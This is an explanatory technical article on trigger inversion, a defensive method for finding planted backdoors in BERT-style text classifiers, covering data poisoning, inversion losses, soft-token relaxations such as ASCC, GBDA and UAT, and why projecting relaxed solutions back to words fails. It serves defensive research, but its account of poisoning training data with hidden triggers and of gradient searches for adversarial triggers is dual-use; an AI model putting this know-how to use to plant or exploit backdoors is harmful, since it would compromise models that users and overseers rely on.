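# Gradient-based trigger inversion for text classifiers through relaxed token spaces

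## What does trigger inversion look for in a text classifier?

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. A backdoored classifier does this normally except when the input contains a secret character, word or phrase called the trigger. Then it outputs the target label, which an attacker chose in advance. Trigger inversion is a way to check a finished model for such a backdoor. The defender has the model and a few ordinary sentences but has never seen the trigger. They search for a short fragment of text that, when inserted into those sentences, makes the model give many of them the same label. A fragment that does so reliably may be the attacker's trigger, or part of it.

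### From a sentence to a label

Most of the classifiers in this research use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or a related model such as DistilBERT or GPT-2. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues) traces the sentence "she has poor judgements" through one of these classifiers. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary (30,522 of them in BERT). Common words are single tokens, while "judgements" splits into "judgement" and "s". BERT also adds a classifier token, CLS, at the front, so the four words become six tokens. Each token has an id number, such as 2869 for "poor".

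The model uses the id as a row number to look up the token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, in a table. Tokens with similar meanings have similar embeddings, whatever their ids. The sentence is now a block of 6 × 768 numbers, which the model combines with information about each token's position.

The transformer, the main body of the network, turns these six vectors into six new ones. Its attention mechanism mixes information between positions, so each new vector reflects both its token and the surrounding context. The new vector at the CLS position, the CLS embedding, serves as a summary of the whole sentence. A small final network computes a probability for each label from this vector, and here "negative" has the highest probability. GPT models have no CLS token at the front and use the vector at the last token instead.

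### How a backdoor gets in

The usual way to install a backdoor is to poison the training data. Sheng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing*, describe the procedure. The attacker picks a trigger, inserts it into some of the training texts, changes the labels of those texts to the target label, and has the model trained on the mixture. Write $f_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss, $D$ for the clean data, $t^*$ for the trigger, $y^*$ for the target label and $x \oplus t^*$ for a text with the trigger inserted. Training then minimises

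$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\ell(f_\theta(x\oplus t^*),\,y^*).$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean text, and the second ties the trigger to the target label.

An attacker can plant a trigger by poisoning very little training data. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Flan-T5-small, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned the negative reviews at a rate of 0.5%, adding the phrase "Tell me seriously." and changing the label to positive. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs from other classes that receive the target label when the trigger is added, was 100%. Accuracy on clean reviews was 90.9%, against 92% for a model without the poison, so an ordinary accuracy test would give little warning. Reading the training data may not reveal the attack either.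 In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace and Zhao (2020) needed only 50 poisoned examples to make a sentiment model frequently predict "positive" for inputs containing "James Bond", and none of the 50 mentioned the phrase.

Most of the test models in this field come from TrojAI, a research programme and public competition in backdoor detection. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced it in 2019. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models, roughly half of them backdoored, in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. The test set for round 6 in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* contains 480 sentiment classifiers trained on product reviews.

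Triggers vary in form. Many attackers choose rare strings such as "cf", which rarely appear in normal text and so do not set off the backdoor by accident. TrojAI's text rounds used single characters, single words such as "immensity", strings of random words, and natural phrases such as "I watched an 8D movie", some of them more than 30 words long. Other attacks have no fixed wording and use a sentence structure or a style of paraphrase as the trigger. Inversion suits these attacks less well because there is no single fragment to recover, although they can leave telltale words in the text. In one data set that Liu and colleagues examined, "when you" appeared in 3 clean training samples and 120 poisoned ones.

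Triggers also differ in which inputs they affect. A universal attack makes the classifier assign the target label to inputs from every other class, while a label-specific attack works only on inputs from one victim class. The two are the same in a classifier with two labels, because there is only one other class. Position can matter too. Some of the triggers in TrojAI rounds 5 and 6 worked anywhere in the input, while others worked only in the first half or only in the second, so a defender who tried the right word in the wrong half would see no effect.

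Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a normal model fail. Wang, Yao and colleagues describe two differences in *Neural Cleanse*, an early scanner for image classifiers. A trigger works on arbitrary inputs, whereas an adversarial change is suited to one input and generally fails on others. A backdoor also requires tampering with the model, which an adversarial example does not. Trigger inversion uses the first difference by requiring one fragment to work on many sentences. It cannot directly check for tampering, because the defender did not observe the model's training.

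### What the defender has to work with

The defender in this literature has full access to the model's weights and has a few clean, correctly labelled sentences, up to 20 per class in the setting of Liu and colleagues. The defender has no triggered inputs or poisoned training data, and does not know which label is the target, or whether there is one. With 20 sentences from a class, ASR can be measured only in steps of five percentage points.

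This is roughly the position of an organisation that downloads a model from a public repository or buys one from a vendor. Reese and colleagues say this is why TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models. Defences that check a suspicious input for out-of-place words can't be used here, because no such input is available before deployment. Detectors that look for statistical anomalies in the weights are fast, but they return only a probability that something is wrong, while inversion also produces text that a person can read and test. If the text is accurate enough, the defender can use it to train the backdoor out of the model.

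Li and colleagues also assume that the defender has no clean model for the same task. Many detectors need such models to set their thresholds, but Li and colleagues object that a defender who had one could use it and discard the suspect model. This objection is weaker for a defender who must scan many models and can set thresholds once on a reference collection such as TrojAI's.

### The inversion loss and the decision

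Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, set out the search formally. Take a candidate fragment $t$ and a supposed target label $y$. Insert $t$ into each of the defender's clean sentences and record the probability that the model gives to $y$. The inversion loss is the average cross-entropy,

$$L_{\text{inv}}(t,y)\;=\;-\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x\in D'}\log p_\theta(y\mid x\oplus t),$$

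where $D'$ is the set of clean sentences. Sentences that already belong to class $y$ reveal little here, so it makes sense to use those from the other classes.

A sentence contributes about 0.01 to the sum if the model gives $y$ a probability of 0.99, about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. One sentence that doesn't flip can therefore raise the average sharply. If 19 sentences out of 20 reach 0.99 and the last stays at 0.01, the average is about 0.24, roughly 24 times what it would be if all 20 had reached 0.99. A very low loss therefore means that the fragment works on nearly all of the defender's sentences.

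Since the target label is unknown, the defender treats each label in turn as the target and looks for the fragment with the lowest loss:

1. For every label $y$, find $t^{[y]}$, the fragment that minimises $L_{\text{inv}}(t,y)$.
2. Keep the pair $(\hat t,\hat y)$ with the lowest loss of all.
3. Report a backdoor if $L_{\text{inv}}(\hat t,\hat y)<\beta$, where $\beta$ is a threshold learned from models whose status is known.

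If the attack may be label-specific, the loop has to run over pairs of victim and target labels, which for five labels means 20 searches instead of five. Each search returns a fragment even for a clean model, because some fragment always has the lowest loss. The only evidence of a backdoor is therefore how low that loss is.

The defender can use that number to judge a model only under two assumptions. The first is that, within a backdoored model, the lowest loss for the true target label is far below the lowest loss for any other label. If this is false, the search may identify the wrong target. The second is that the lowest loss in a backdoored model is far below the lowest loss in a clean one. If this is false, no value of $\beta$ separates the two groups. When the assumptions fail, the defender can end up with a spurious trigger, a candidate that makes a clean model look backdoored or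 that the search returns instead of the injected trigger. The opposite error is a missed trigger, which the attacker injected but the search or the threshold fails to expose.

Both assumptions are plausible because poisoning trains the model to respond strongly to one particular fragment, but the training objective guarantees neither. It lowers the loss for the injected trigger but does not prevent the loss from also being low for other fragments, other labels or other models. The assumptions can also hold only for reasonably short fragments. Even a clean classifier may well answer "positive" when a glowing review is pasted into a negative one, and Liu and colleagues note that an optimiser allowed enough words easily finds a sequence that flips a clean sentiment model's prediction on every sentence.

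Even a search over single tokens can fail to identify the target class or the trigger. Li and colleagues added each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in their Flan-T5 vocabulary to the clean reviews and measured the model's probability for the correct class minus its probability for the supposed target. A lower score means a stronger push towards the target. In the poisoned model, where the true target was "positive", the best token for "positive" was "Effective", with a score of 0.241. The best token for "negative" was "bland", at 0.064, so the wrong label looked easier to reach. In the clean model, "awful" scored 0.084, almost as low as the best token in the poisoned one. The only word from the real trigger to rank near the top was "seriously", which came 830th for the positive class.

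This test used a difference of probabilities instead of cross-entropy, and it tried single tokens even though the trigger was three words long. The words of a trigger could in principle have weak effects individually and a strong effect together, but Li and colleagues report that the full phrase was not among the highest-ranking three-token candidates either. Sentiment is probably an unfavourable case for the two assumptions, because many ordinary words express one label or the other.

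### Why the image method does not carry over

The remaining problem is how to find the fragment with the lowest loss. For images, Wang and colleagues used gradient descent on pixels. Their candidate trigger has a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the altured image is $(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$. The search minimises the cross-entropy to the supposed target label plus a penalty on the total size of the mask. The colours and mask values are continuous, so the gradient of the loss shows how to adjust them at every pixel, and many small adjustments produce a trigger. On a handwritten-digit model with a 16-pixel trigger, the recovered mask had a total size of 12 and was in the same place as the real trigger. The scanner repeats the search for every label and reports a backdoor if one label needs an unusually small trigger compared with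 the others. This comparison doesn't work with only two labels, as in most sentiment models, because both trigger sizes are equally far from their median and neither can be an outlier. This is one reason to prefer a fixed threshold on the loss for text.

The gradient step fails at the token lookup. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a token id can't be changed by a small amount in any meaningful way. Id 2869 means "poor", 2870 is simply the next entry in the vocabulary, and 2869.3 does not exist. According to Shen and colleagues, the chain of derivatives fails because tokens are chosen from a discrete list and because the table lookup cuts off the gradient on its way back from the loss. Backpropagation can show how to change the 768 numbers of an embedding to lower the loss, but not which token to pick.

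Trying every possible trigger is practical only for the shortest ones. Testing each of BERT's 30,522 tokens on 20 sentences takes about 610,000 runs of the model, which is feasible. But there are about 28 trillion three-token sequences, and Li and colleagues put the number at more than 3 quadrillion for the larger vocabularies of recent language models. Text scanners therefore still depend on gradients, which they get either by searching among the embeddings directly or by replacing the token lookup with a weighted average of the embedding table's rows.

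## How can gradients be used to search for words?

Gradients cannot pass through a token lookup, but a multiplication can produce the same embedding and does give them a slope to follow. Write $M$ for the embedding table, with one row $e_j$ for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary (in BERT, 30,522 rows of 768 numbers). In place of a token's id, take its one-hot vector $h$, a list of $V$ numbers with a 1 in the token's position and zeros elsewhere. If the 1 is in position $k$, then

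$$hM=\sum_{j=1}^{V}h_j\,e_j=e_k,$$

because every other term is zero. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with "way", which is token 2126 in BERT. Multiplying its one-hot vector by the table gives the embedding that the lookup would have returned, so the model's output for ordinary text stays the same.

Unlike a token id, the numbers in $h$ can change gradually. If $h$ has 0.7 in one position and 0.3 in another, the product is a blend of two embeddings. No text corresponds to that input, but the network still computes a probability for each label, and backpropagation computes how to adjust the 0.7 and the 0.3 to lower the inversion loss. This is called a relaxation because it replaces the discrete set of token choices with a continuous set that contains it.

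Most of the searches below come from work on adversarial examples between 2019 and 2021, which backdoor researchers then adapted. The idea also appeared in privacy research, where *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey of ways to extract private data from models, describes how Song and Raghunathan made a search over sentences differentiable by using weighted averages of embeddings. The methods differ mainly in how far they let the search move from real tokens.

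### Free vectors

The loosest search ignores the embedding table. A trigger of $m$ tokens becomes $m$ vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$, each free to take any value in $\mathbb{R}^{768}$, and every step moves them against the gradient:

$$v_i\leftarrow v_i-\eta\,\nabla_{v_i}L_{\text{inv}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A ten-token trigger has 7,680 numbers to adjust, and the search usually has little trouble reaching a low loss. But nothing keeps the vectors near the embeddings of real tokens, which occupy a tiny part of the space. Liu and colleagues tried this on a TrojAI model with the trigger "immensity". They found a vector that flipped all 20 of their clean sentences, but the nearest word to it, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them.

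### Weighted averages of tokens

A tighter search allows only weighted averages of the rows of $M$:

$$\mathcal{H}=\Big\{\sum_{j=1}^{V}\alpha_j e_j \;:\; \alpha_j\ge 0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{V}\alpha_j=1\Big\}.$$

This set is the convex hull of the token embeddings. In two dimensions, it would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board, one per token. The list of weights $\alpha$ is a soft token, and a one-hot $\alpha$ gives a real token. Requiring the weights to sum to one keeps the average within the range of real embeddings. Liu and colleagues warn that weights with a larger sum can produce exceptionally large values, which may cause behaviour that training did not shape.

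Gradient descent would soon break the two conditions on $\alpha$ if it changed the weights directly. The usual solution is to give each token an unrestricted score $w_j$ and compute the weights with a softmax:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/T)}{\sum_{k=1}^{V}\exp(w_k/T)}.$$

The weights are then always positive and sum to 1. The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the softmax spreads them. If four tokens have weights of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05 at $T=1$, the same scores at $T=0.1$ give the first token 0.76, the second 0.24 and the other two almost nothing. A softmax weight never reaches exactly 1, so the search can approach a real token but never reach it exactly. Dynamic bound-scaling, the method of Shen and colleagues, changes the temperature during the search to get close to a real token.

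The hull is smaller than the whole embedding space, but describing a point in it takes more numbers, so a ten-token trigger now has 305,220 scores instead of 7,680 coordinates. Many different lists of weights therefore produce exactly the same embedding and loss, and their largest weights may belong to different tokens. The weights depend partly on the path the search took, which is a reason to be cautious about treating them as evidence about the trigger.

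The two main text scanners, PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling, both start from this relaxation. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes them as searching for a sequence of weightings over the vocabulary, each of which should end up with a weight of 1 on a single entry. PICCOLO weights whole words instead of tokens.

### ASCC: from synonym lists to the whole vocabulary

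Shen and colleagues took the hull from *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for training classifiers to give the same answer when an attacker swaps words for synonyms. Dong, Ji and colleagues could not train on every combination of substitutes, because an average film review in their data had about $6^{108}$ of them. They needed a continuous region around each word that contained all its substitutes and little else.

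The convex hull of a word's substitutes is the smallest convex region that contains them all. Earlier defences used two other shapes. A ball of fixed radius around the word's embedding may leave out some of the substitutes. An axis-aligned box contains them all but also includes a lot of useless space, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), looks for the mixture of synonyms that most damages the classifier. For a text of $n$ words it maximises

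$$L(\hat x,y)-\frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(\alpha_i),\qquad H(\alpha_i)=-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij},$$

where $\hat x$ is the text with mixtures in place of words, $y$ is its correct label and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The entropy $H$ is zero for a one-hot vector and highest when all the weights are equal, so the penalty pushes each mixture towards a single synonym. Dong and colleagues then trained the classifier on these worst cases. One of their film-review classifiers kept 79.0% accuracy under an attack that evolves a population of altered texts, while a normally trained one fell to 1.0%.

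The sparsity penalty contributed to this result. For another model, accuracy under a second attack was 61.6% with no penalty and 75.7% with $\mu=10$. Raising $\mu$ to 15 increased accuracy further under that attack but reduced it under the first. Dong and colleagues concluded that too much weight on sparsity prevents the search from finding strong perturbations.

Shen and colleagues turned ASCC into a trigger search by replacing its synonym lists with the whole vocabulary. Their search lowers the loss for a supposed target label instead of raising the loss for the correct one, and it looks for one set of soft tokens that works on all the clean sentences. It minimises $L_{\text{inv}}$ plus the entropy penalty.

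A mixture of synonyms is unlikely to stray far from a real word, because a synonym list has only around ten entries and their embeddings are probably fairly close together. The larger vocabulary allows mixtures of completely unrelated tokens at every position in the trigger. It also raises the maximum penalty, since ten equal weights have an entropy of about 2.3 and 30,522 equal weights have one of about 10.3. Shen and colleagues kept $\mu=10$, so the penalty can reach 103, compared with a cross-entropy of 4.6 for a sentence where the model gives the target label a probability of 0.01. A value of $\mu$ tuned on short lists may not suit this problem. In one backdoored model, Shen and colleagues saw the loss drop quickly in a region away from the trigger, then go back up when the penalty forced the search onto real tokens in that region.

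### GBDA: random soft tokens

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, added randomness to the weighted average. Their Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) searches for a probability distribution over texts, from which they then draw real ones. In its original form, it alters one text of $n$ tokens so that a classifier mislabels it:

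1. Set up a matrix of scores $\Theta$ with a row for each token of the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Set every score to 0 except that of the original token in each row, which starts at 12 or 15. With BERT's vocabulary, a softmax of these scores gives the original token a probability of about 0.84 or 0.99, so the search begins close to the original text.
2. For every score, draw a random number $g_{ij}$ from the Gumbel distribution. One way is to draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $-\log(-\log u)$.
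3. Add the noise to the scores and apply the softmax, which gives a random soft token for each position:

$$\tilde\pi_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{V}\exp\big((\Theta_{ik}+g_{ik})/T\big)}.$$

4. Multiply the soft tokens by the embedding table, run the classifier and compute the loss.
5. Average the loss over ten such draws, update $\Theta$ with the gradient, and repeat for 100 iterations.
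6. Draw real tokens with the probabilities $\text{softmax}(\Theta_i)$, and stop when a text fools the classifier or after 100 attempts.

Gumbel noise is suitable here because the token with the highest noisy score is a random draw with exactly the probabilities that the ordinary softmax would give. If those probabilities are 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, the first token scores highest in 45% of draws, the second in 40%, and so on. As $T$ approaches 0, each soft token approaches the one-hot vector of the token with the highest noisy score.

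GBDA's samples lie in the same convex hull as before, but at a low temperature most of them are close to real tokens. A plain softmax gives the model one fixed average of tokens, so a blend can score well even when none of its tokens would do so alone. GBDA evaluates the model at many points, most of them dominated by one token, so such a blend gets a worse average loss. At higher temperatures the samples are blends again, and this advantage fades.

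The loss in step 4 also includes a term that uses a language model to favour fluent text and a term that keeps the meaning close to the original. Without the fluency term, Guo and colleagues obtained strings such as "Thecom Commission". With both terms, the attack cut the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%. Some draws fail even after a successful search, because the search lowers the loss of soft tokens and the final test uses real ones.

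When the chosen tokens are joined into a string, the tokeniser may later split that string into different tokens. In one case the search chose "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokeniser split the word into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens changed in this way, with little effect on the attack.

Liu and colleagues adapted GBDA to look for backdoors. They insert the same few adjustable soft tokens into every clean sentence, keep the sentence's own tokens as fixed one-hot vectors, and adjust the soft tokens to lower the inversion loss. The result is a universal fragment rather than an edit to a single text. This method requires inserting tokens, whereas the original attack can only replace them, which Guo and colleagues list as a limitation. GBDA's initialization from the original text and its similarity term are no longer needed, because a trigger has no original wording. A fluency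 term could hurt the search when the trigger is a rare string like "cf". Later work applied GBDA beyond classifiers, and *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) includes it among the methods for finding triggers in text-generating models.

### UAT: ranking real tokens

A gradient-based search can also stay within the vocabulary. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings that make a model give a chosen answer on any input. Their method, which Shen and colleagues call UAT, works with a string of real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to predict which replacements are worth trying.

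Suppose that the token in one position has the embedding $e$, and let $g=\nabla_e L$ be the gradient of the loss at that embedding, averaged over a batch of inputs. For a replacement with the embedding $e'$, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

$$L(e')\approx L(e)+(e'-e)^{\top}g.$$

The terms $L(e)$ and $e^{\top}g$ are the same for every possible replacement. The most promising one is therefore the token with the lowest score

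$$s_j=e_j^{\top}g.$$

Multiplying the table $M$ by $g$ gives the scores for the whole vocabulary at once. For BERT this takes about 23 million multiplications, which is less computation than running the model on a single sentence.

Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens, with embeddings (2, 0) for "film", (0, 2) for "plot", (1, 1) for "acting" and (−2, −1) for "cf". If the current token is "plot" and the gradient is (−0.4, −0.1), the scores are −0.8 for "film", −0.5 for "acting", −0.2 for "plot" and 0.9 for "cf". The approximation predicts that changing "plot" to "film" will lower the loss by 0.6.

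The prediction may be wrong, because a Taylor approximation is reliable only for small changes and replacing a token is a large one. Wallace and colleagues therefore take the $k$ tokens with the best scores (20 for sentiment models), run the model with each, and keep the one with the lowest actual loss. They start from a neutral string such as "the the the" and go through the positions from left to right repeatedly. A beam search, which carries several partial strings forward, gave little or no improvement on classifiers.

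Wallace and colleagues used this method to find "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a sentiment model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed at the front of each review. The model had no planted backdoor. They barred sentiment words from the search, which could otherwise have returned something as obvious as "amazing". Restarts from different strings reached similar losses, which they took as evidence that several effective triggers exist.

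The soft methods depend on the same scores. Since the embedding is $hM$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the $j$-th entry of $h$ is exactly $s_j$. For a softmax mixture, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\frac{\alpha_j}{T}\Big(s_j-\sum_{k=1}^{V}\alpha_k s_k\Big),$$

with the gradient $g$ now taken at the mixture. Descent raises a token's weight when its score is better than the weighted average. The factor $\alpha_j$ means that a token with a weight of 0.0001 receives a thousandth of the push that an equally good token receives at 0.1. The optimiser in most of these methods, Adam, scales each step by the size of recent gradients and so makes up for much of the difference. UAT has no such factor, and it can jump to any token in a single step.

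UAT computes every loss on real tokens, so the defender can test exactly the text that the search returns. However, each step relies on a local approximation, which Dong and colleagues criticise for often missing the worst case. When Shen and colleagues adapted UAT as a backdoor scanner, the loss fluctuated from step to step and the search settled on poor triggers. But they set $k=1$, so the search accepted the top-ranked token without trying any others. Wallace and colleagues had found that more candidates greatly improved the results, so the comparison probably understates what UAT can do.

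Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used attack on recent language models, still searches by substituting single tokens. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) note in *GPT, But Backwards* that GCG did better than GBDA at finding triggers in a language model.

### From numbers back to text

The other searches end with vectors or weights, which the defender has to turn into tokens. This step is called projection, and there are three common rules for it.

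The **nearest embedding** method chooses the token whose embedding is closest to the resulting vector $v$, that is, $\arg\min_j\lVert v-e_j\rVert_2$. It is one of the few options when $v$ was optimized as a free vector, because a free vector has no token weights to choose from.

**Largest weight.** Choose $\arg\max_j\alpha_j$. This works for soft tokens and needs no distances.

Top-$K$ selection keeps the $K$ tokens with the largest weights in each position. It then inserts them into the clean sentences, alone and in combination, and counts how many sentences change predicted label.

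The rules can disagree. Suppose a search over the four-token vocabulary ends with weights of 0.45 for "film", 0.40 for "plot", 0.05 for "acting" and 0.10 for "cf". The resulting mixture is

$$0.45\,(2,0)+0.40\,(0,2)+0.05\,(1,1)+0.10\,(-2,-1)=(0.75,\,0.75).$$

| Token | Embedding | Weight | Distance from (0.75, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | (2, 0) | 0.45 | 1.46 |
| plot | (0, 2) | 0.40 | 1.46 |
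| acting | (1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| cf | (−2, −1) | 0.10 | 3.26 |

The token with the largest weight is "film", but the nearest embedding belongs to "acting", which has the smallest weight. "Acting" is nearest only because it lies between the two tokens that make up most of the mixture. Neither rule accounts for the model's behaviour, so either token could have no effect on how the model classifies the sentences. With $K=2$, the defender would test both "film" and "plot" on the model.

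That check takes more compute as triggers get longer. Ten candidates in each of three positions give 1,000 ordered combinations, or 20,000 runs of the model on 20 sentences. Ten positions would give ten billion combinations. The check can also only find the trigger if the candidates for each position include the right token. The trigger "immensity" consists of the tokens "im", "men" and "sity", but when Liu and colleagues ran their version of GBDA with three soft tokens, the top choices were "im", "van" and "duty". These had an ASR of 0.7, and no combination of the top ten candidates did better. The real trigger had an ASR of 1.0.

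Even when the list includes the right tokens, the trigger may not rank near the top. When Li and colleagues ranked three-token candidates for their poisoned sentiment model, the real trigger came 1,892nd. The other candidates included words such as "beautifully" and "proficient".

A search can also project at each step. Wallace and colleagues tried taking a small gradient step from the current embedding and then moving to the nearest token, but this converged more slowly than ranking tokens by score. One likely reason is that a step shorter than half the distance to the closest other token always returns to the token it started from. In the four-token example, any step from "plot" shorter than 0.71 returns to "plot". A later method, PEZ, avoids this by keeping the free vector between steps and using the nearest token only to compute the gradient, so small steps can add up.

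Skapars and colleagues also kept the soft tokens, but at every step they tested the real tokens with the largest weights and stopped if those solved the problem. Their method, SODA, reconstructs a language model's input from its output. It exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens, four times the rate of the next-best method. The recovery rate depended on how much of the output they could see. For inputs of fewer than four tokens, SODA recovered 99.9% when it had the model's scores for every possible next token, but 0.7% when it had only the one token the model produced. A backdoor scanner is closer to the second case because it has only a suspected target label, although it can test each fragment on several sentences.

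## Why does a relaxed solution fail when it is turned back into words?

A gradient search lowers the loss of a vector or a soft token, but an attacker can only type real tokens, and the two losses can be far apart. Write $\mathcal V$ for the vocabulary and $\mathcal H$ for the convex hull of its embeddings. For a fragment with $m$ positions, the lowest losses over free vectors, over mixtures and over real tokens satisfy

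$$\min_{v\in(\mathbb R^{768})^m}L_{\text{inv}}(v,y)\;\le\;\min_{v\in\mathcal H^m}L_{\text{inv}}(v,y)\;\le\;\min_{t\in\mathcal V^m}L_{\text{inv}}(t,y).$$

A real token is a mixture with all its weight on one token, and every mixture is a vector. Adding candidates can't make the best one worse, so the best mixture is at least as good as the best real token, and the best vector is at least as good as the best mixture. This argument doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so it holds for both clean and backdoored models.

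A low relaxed loss is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. In a backdoored model, the injected trigger makes the right-hand term small, so the other two must be small as well. In a clean model, the right-hand term should be large, but the other two can still be small. The assumption that backdoored models reach far lower losses than clean ones is about real tokens and doesn't carry over to mixtures. When Shen and colleagues searched the hull of two TrojAI sentiment models, one backdoored and one clean, without lowering the temperature, the loss became extremely small in both.

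A high relaxed minimum would be more informative than a low one. If every mixture had a loss of at least $\beta$, so would every real fragment of the same length, and the defender could rule out a trigger of that length. But gradient descent can't establish this, because it finds a low loss without proving that no mixture has a lower one.

Suppose that a search ends at the mixtures $v$, and that projection turns them into the tokens $P(v)$. The relaxation gap is

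$$L_{\text{inv}}(P(v),y)-L_{\text{inv}}(v,y).$$

It can't be negative if $v$ is the true minimum. Its size depends on how the model handles inputs that are not tokens.

### Inputs that never occur in training

During training, a text classifier receives only rows of its embedding table, combined with position information. Training corrects the model's output on those inputs, and Shen and colleagues describe its behaviour everywhere else as "largely undefined". The model still computes a definite probability for any other vector, but training does not ensure that this probability is sensible. A gradient search for low losses in this region therefore tends to find the places where the output is most misleading.

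Such places are probably common, because a vector can vary in far more ways than a token. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) forced a language model with 70 million parameters to produce one chosen token. This took control of about eight input tokens, but only about 1/24 of the numbers in a single token's vector. Fort attributes this nearly 200-fold difference to the number of bits each carries. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits, while a vector of 512 numbers stored at 16 bits each carries 8,192. Across models of different sizes, controlling one bit of output took between 16 and 25 bits of input.

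The same count gives a rough estimate for a trigger search. The labels of 20 sentences in a two-label classifier are 20 bits of output, which would take 320 to 500 bits of input to control. One BERT token carries about 15 bits and ten carry 149, whereas a single free vector of 768 numbers carries 12,288. By this estimate, one free vector should easily flip all 20 labels in any model, while ten real tokens should usually fail unless the model is unusually sensitive to them. The estimate is crude because Fort studied text generation, and because the 20 labels are not independent, since one strongly positive adjective can push all of them the same way.

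Models do respond predictably to some mixtures, though. In *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026) gave mixtures of tokens to four language models that fill in several masked positions at once and had not been trained on such inputs. They then tried to match each model's predictions by combining its predictions for the separate tokens. An ordinary average fitted poorly. A normalised product, which gives an outcome a low probability if the prediction for any heavily weighted token does, was closer in all four models. In one model, the product's divergence from the actual predictions was 0.04, against 0.21 for the average.

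If either rule always held, a blend of two tokens that each fail to flip a sentence's label would also fail, and relaxed searches would seldom go wrong in this way. But Kawamura and colleagues mixed tokens that the model rated as likely in that position, and the embeddings of those tokens pointed in fairly similar directions. A trigger search can mix any tokens in the vocabulary, and it optimizes toward exceptions to the rule. Even mixtures of likely tokens can make a model's text unstable or repetitive when the model receives them repeatedly, as *CoTS* (2026) notes in proposing a way for language models to reason with averaged embeddings.

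### When the nearest token does nothing

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, found a clear failure of projection. They optimised a single free vector that kept an unmodified 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from finishing its answers. With the vector in front of the question, the model ran to the length limit on all 50 test problems, compared with only one without the vector. When they replaced the vector with the nearest real token, the loss typically returned to its level before the search.

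One attempt to close the gap added random noise to the vector at every step, which favours solutions in the middle of a wide low-loss region, where a real token is more likely to lie. The search still converged when the noise was ten times as large as the typical spread of the real embeddings, but the nearest token had no useful effect. The vector had probably moved far outside the range of real embeddings, since noise of that size would swamp an ordinary embedding. Projecting every 300 steps did not work either. The loss jumped at each projection, and the jumps did not shrink over time. This model had no planted trigger, so a defender who scanned a clean model with free vectors could see much the same result.

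Projection can also produce readable text that is unrelated to the task the vectors perform. In *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues trained free vectors as a prompt that made GPT-2 carry out one of five classification tasks. They added a penalty for straying from a chosen text, and used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, including instructions for other tasks and a line of computer code. On film reviews, the vectors reached an average accuracy of 91.9%, against 92.4% without the penalty, while their nearest tokens reproduced the chosen text almost perfectly. One set of vectors sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, but projected to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.

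Khashabi and colleagues attribute this failure to the geometry of projection. Infinitely many vectors around each token's embedding project to that token, and a deep network can respond to them very differently. Short prompts left less room for this. With only four tokens, it was hard to match the chosen text without losing accuracy. Many triggers are that short, so their projections might be somewhat more trustworthy. However, flipping every sentence to one label constrains the vectors less than classifying sentences correctly does.

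### Many weightings, one input

Searching over weights instead of free vectors does not remove the problem. A list of word weights is just another way to describe a point in the embedding space, as Khashabi and colleagues point out, and it adds an ambiguity of its own. One position of the trigger has 30,522 weights, but the network receives only the 768 coordinates of the mixture $\alpha M$. Two weightings $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ give the network exactly the same input whenever

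$$(\alpha-\alpha')M=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{j=1}^{V}(\alpha_j-\alpha'_j)=0.$$

These are 769 equations in 30,522 unknowns. The weights can therefore change in at least 30,522 − 769 = 29,753 independent directions without affecting the embedding, the model's output or the loss. A softmax keeps every weight above zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions is always possible.

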